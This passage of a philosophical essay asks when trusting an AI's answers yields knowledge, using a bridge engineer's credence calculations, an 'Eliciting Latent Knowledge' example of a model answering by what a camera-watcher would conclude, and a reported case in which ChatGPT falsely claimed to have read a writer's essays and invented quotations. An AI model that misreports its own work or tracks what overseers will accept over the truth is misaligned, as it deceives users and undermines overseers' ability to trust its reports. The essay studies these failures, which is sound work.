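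Even if the residents succeed, they can't tell whether to boil their water, stay away from the birds or move house. But they can know and understand the closely related fact that people in towns where the light flashes tend to die younger.

Cappelen and Dever suggest that people could also look for a human content that roughly matches the alien one. For example, "I am in pain" reports pain instead of expressing it as "ouch" does, but it still tells a listener most of what he needs to know. People might also learn the category from examples, as the grandmasters seem to have done with some of AlphaZero's concepts.

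Neither method is sure to work, but the residents at least know that "gloobish" sorts things into those that have a feature and those that don't. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a map-making system that keeps redesigning its methods, using unfamiliar geometries and symbols that work only in combination, until nobody can recognise its output as a map and there is no statement for anyone to believe.

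### Questions that nobody can check

The case for knowledge assumed that the AI had a good record, and people can keep such a record only on questions they can check. As Petruzella observes, people trust AI systems' factual answers because they can check them, not because they understand how the systems produce them. The engineer can't check whether a new kind of bridge will stand for a century. Her record of the AI's answers may come from shorter spans and older designs, much as Simon's record came from theorems that other Martians could prove.

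In a 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave an early explanation of why such a record may not carry over. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The people train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" by rewarding the answers they can confirm. Training might produce a system whose answers depend on what has happened to the diamond, or one whose answers depend on what a person watching the camera would conclude. As long as the picture is accurate, both give the same answers and earn the same rewards. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the first system will answer "no" and the second will answer "yes", and the people watching won't know which kind they have.

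Similarly, the engineer's system may have learned either which designs stay up or which ones expert reviewers accept. For ordinary bridges these are the same designs, because the reviewers are good at their job, but the two may differ when no reviewer can follow the design.

Duede argues more generally that success on test data is not enough *by itself* to justify trust in a model. Developers test a model on new examples, but these usually come from the same pool as the training examples. Training can yield many models that do equally well on the test and then behave very differently in use. In some subjects, extreme events are also much more common than in a bell curve, so even a large test set will miss many kinds of them. That matters for a bridge that might fail only in a freak storm. Since nobody can read the network's reasoning, nobody can tell in advance which models will fail. Duede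 still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on these models.

Chatbots can already please people without being right. Developers train them partly on human ratings, and Stone and Stojnić cite research in which raters often preferred an answer that convincingly supported their mistaken belief. Stone and Stojnić's main example comes from the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who in 2025 asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to mention to a literary agent. It called one essay "stunning" without having retrieved the text. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word," and quoted lines she had never written. She noticed because she knew her essays, but someone who hadn't read them would have seen only detailed praise with quotations.

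Chatbots' outputs about their own consciousness are harder to check. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced their usual denial of consciousness to the small set of example dialogues that developers used later in training. The denial was common there but hardly appeared in the much larger body of text from which the models first learned. It may well be true, but if a chatbot would output it whether or not it was true, it is poor evidence, however often the same chatbot is right about capital cities.

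Scientists naturally respond to doubts about reliability by running more tests. *AI Is Changing Science* (Mihai, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates at this year's Lindau meeting said trust in AI still depends on such testing. This is good advice wherever a test exists, but the only direct test of the engineer's bridge takes a hundred years.

### How confident should the engineer be?

Suppose the system has been right about 98 per cent of the yes-or-no questions that people could check. The engineer thinks there is a 0.8 chance that this reliability carries over to her kind of question. She gives the other 0.2 to the possibility that it doesn't, in which case she expects the answers to be right half the time, like a coin toss. Her credence that the answer is right, meaning her confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, should be:

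(0.8 × 0.98) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.784 + 0.100 = 0.884

This leaves 0.116, or more than one chance in nine, that the answer is wrong.

It would be strange to call this knowledge, because "I know the bridge will hold, but there's more than a one-in-nine chance that it won't" sounds like a contradiction. Higher confidence alone wouldn't be enough. Someone with one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery can be 0.999999 confident that it will lose, but many philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw. The engineer's doubt is more damaging than the ticket holder's because it is about whether her source is reliable on questions like hers, and a serious doubt of that kind is a defeater. So even if the bridge does stand for a century, her true belief falls short of knowledge. If believing something means being sure of it, she may not even have a belief.

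Her colleague is certain that the bridge will hold and has never considered that the system's record might not apply to it. If the system is reliable about such bridges, some philosophers would say he knows the bridge will hold, because they think knowledge requires only a reliable source and no reason for doubt. Oddly, he would then lose that knowledge by thinking as carefully as she has. It seems better to say that he should have had the same doubt.

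Testing the system on another 10,000 checkable questions of the same kind will not help her. She would expect it to get 98 per cent right whether or not its reliability carries over, so her credence that it carries over should stay at 0.8. She needs a test whose likely result depends on whether it does. Suppose an archive has the original plans of five unusual bridges, all built a century ago, and the system has no information about what became of them. The chance that it correctly answers whether each one lasted is about 0.904 (0.98 to the fifth power) if its reliability carries over, but only about 0.031 if it is guessing. If it gets all five right, her 0.8 should rise to about 0.991, and her credence in its answer about her own bridge to about 0.976. That looks much more like a good basis for knowledge, but it assumes that the old bridges are enough like the new one, so some of the original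 doubt remains.

The figure of 0.884 also does not show a risk that arises when many people rely on the same system. If the system gives answers about 100 new designs, the engineer should expect, on her figures, either about 98 or about 50 to be right, rather than about 88. A hundred human engineers who were each right 88 per cent of the time would be much less likely to fail together.

Even assuming the accuracy of a coin toss may be too optimistic. If the system has learned to predict what reviewers accept, it will approve exactly the bad designs that look good to a reviewer. If its answers in such cases were right only one time in ten, her credence should be 0.784 + 0.020 = 0.804.

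### An honest source can be wrong or misread

Suppose developers could ensure that a system's answers always matched its own calculations. The system would be honest in this sense, and if it calculated that the stolen diamond was gone, it would say so. This would remove one important reason for doubt. But, as in Graham's account of testimony, the system must also be competent, and the listener must work out what it means.

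An honest system can be incompetent. If its storm data cover only the past sixty years and the climate is changing, it may accurately report its calculation that the bridge will hold, and the bridge may still fall.

The engineer could also misread a correct answer. The system might use "hold" for any bridge that doesn't collapse, while she takes it to mean that lorries can still cross in the ninetieth year. Cappelen and Dever warn that an AI system could use English words with meanings of its own, so that "Lucie is high risk" might not mean that Lucie is high risk. Stone and Stojnić would presumably say that the sentence means what it means in English, so the mistake is in the answer, not in the reading. The lorry drivers are in the same danger either way. An honest system has an advantage here, because the engineer can ask it directly whether lorries will still be able to cross in the ninetieth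 year.

A misreading is harder to catch when the concept is unfamiliar. If the researchers decide that "gloobish" roughly means "polluted", the council may spend years cleaning the river while the light keeps flashing. The residents can't ask the right follow-up question because they don't know which familiar things the feature involves.

### Four verdicts

Trust in a system is earned when people have good evidence that it is reliable on the kind of question they are asking, not only on questions they can easily check. For the answers about "gloobish", such evidence would also rule out an empty belief. A system can have a good record with a word only if some of its answers could have been wrong, and they could have been wrong only if the word stands for something.

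| | Trust earned | Trust not earned |
|---|---|---|
| Words grasped ("This design will hold") | Knowledge that the bridge will hold, if it will, without knowing why | A belief about the bridge that falls short of knowledge, even if it is true |
| Words not grasped ("This town is gloobish") | Knowledge that the answer is true, and at most a borrowed belief about the town that the residents can hardly use | An empty belief if the word stands for nothing; otherwise a borrowed belief that falls short of knowledge |
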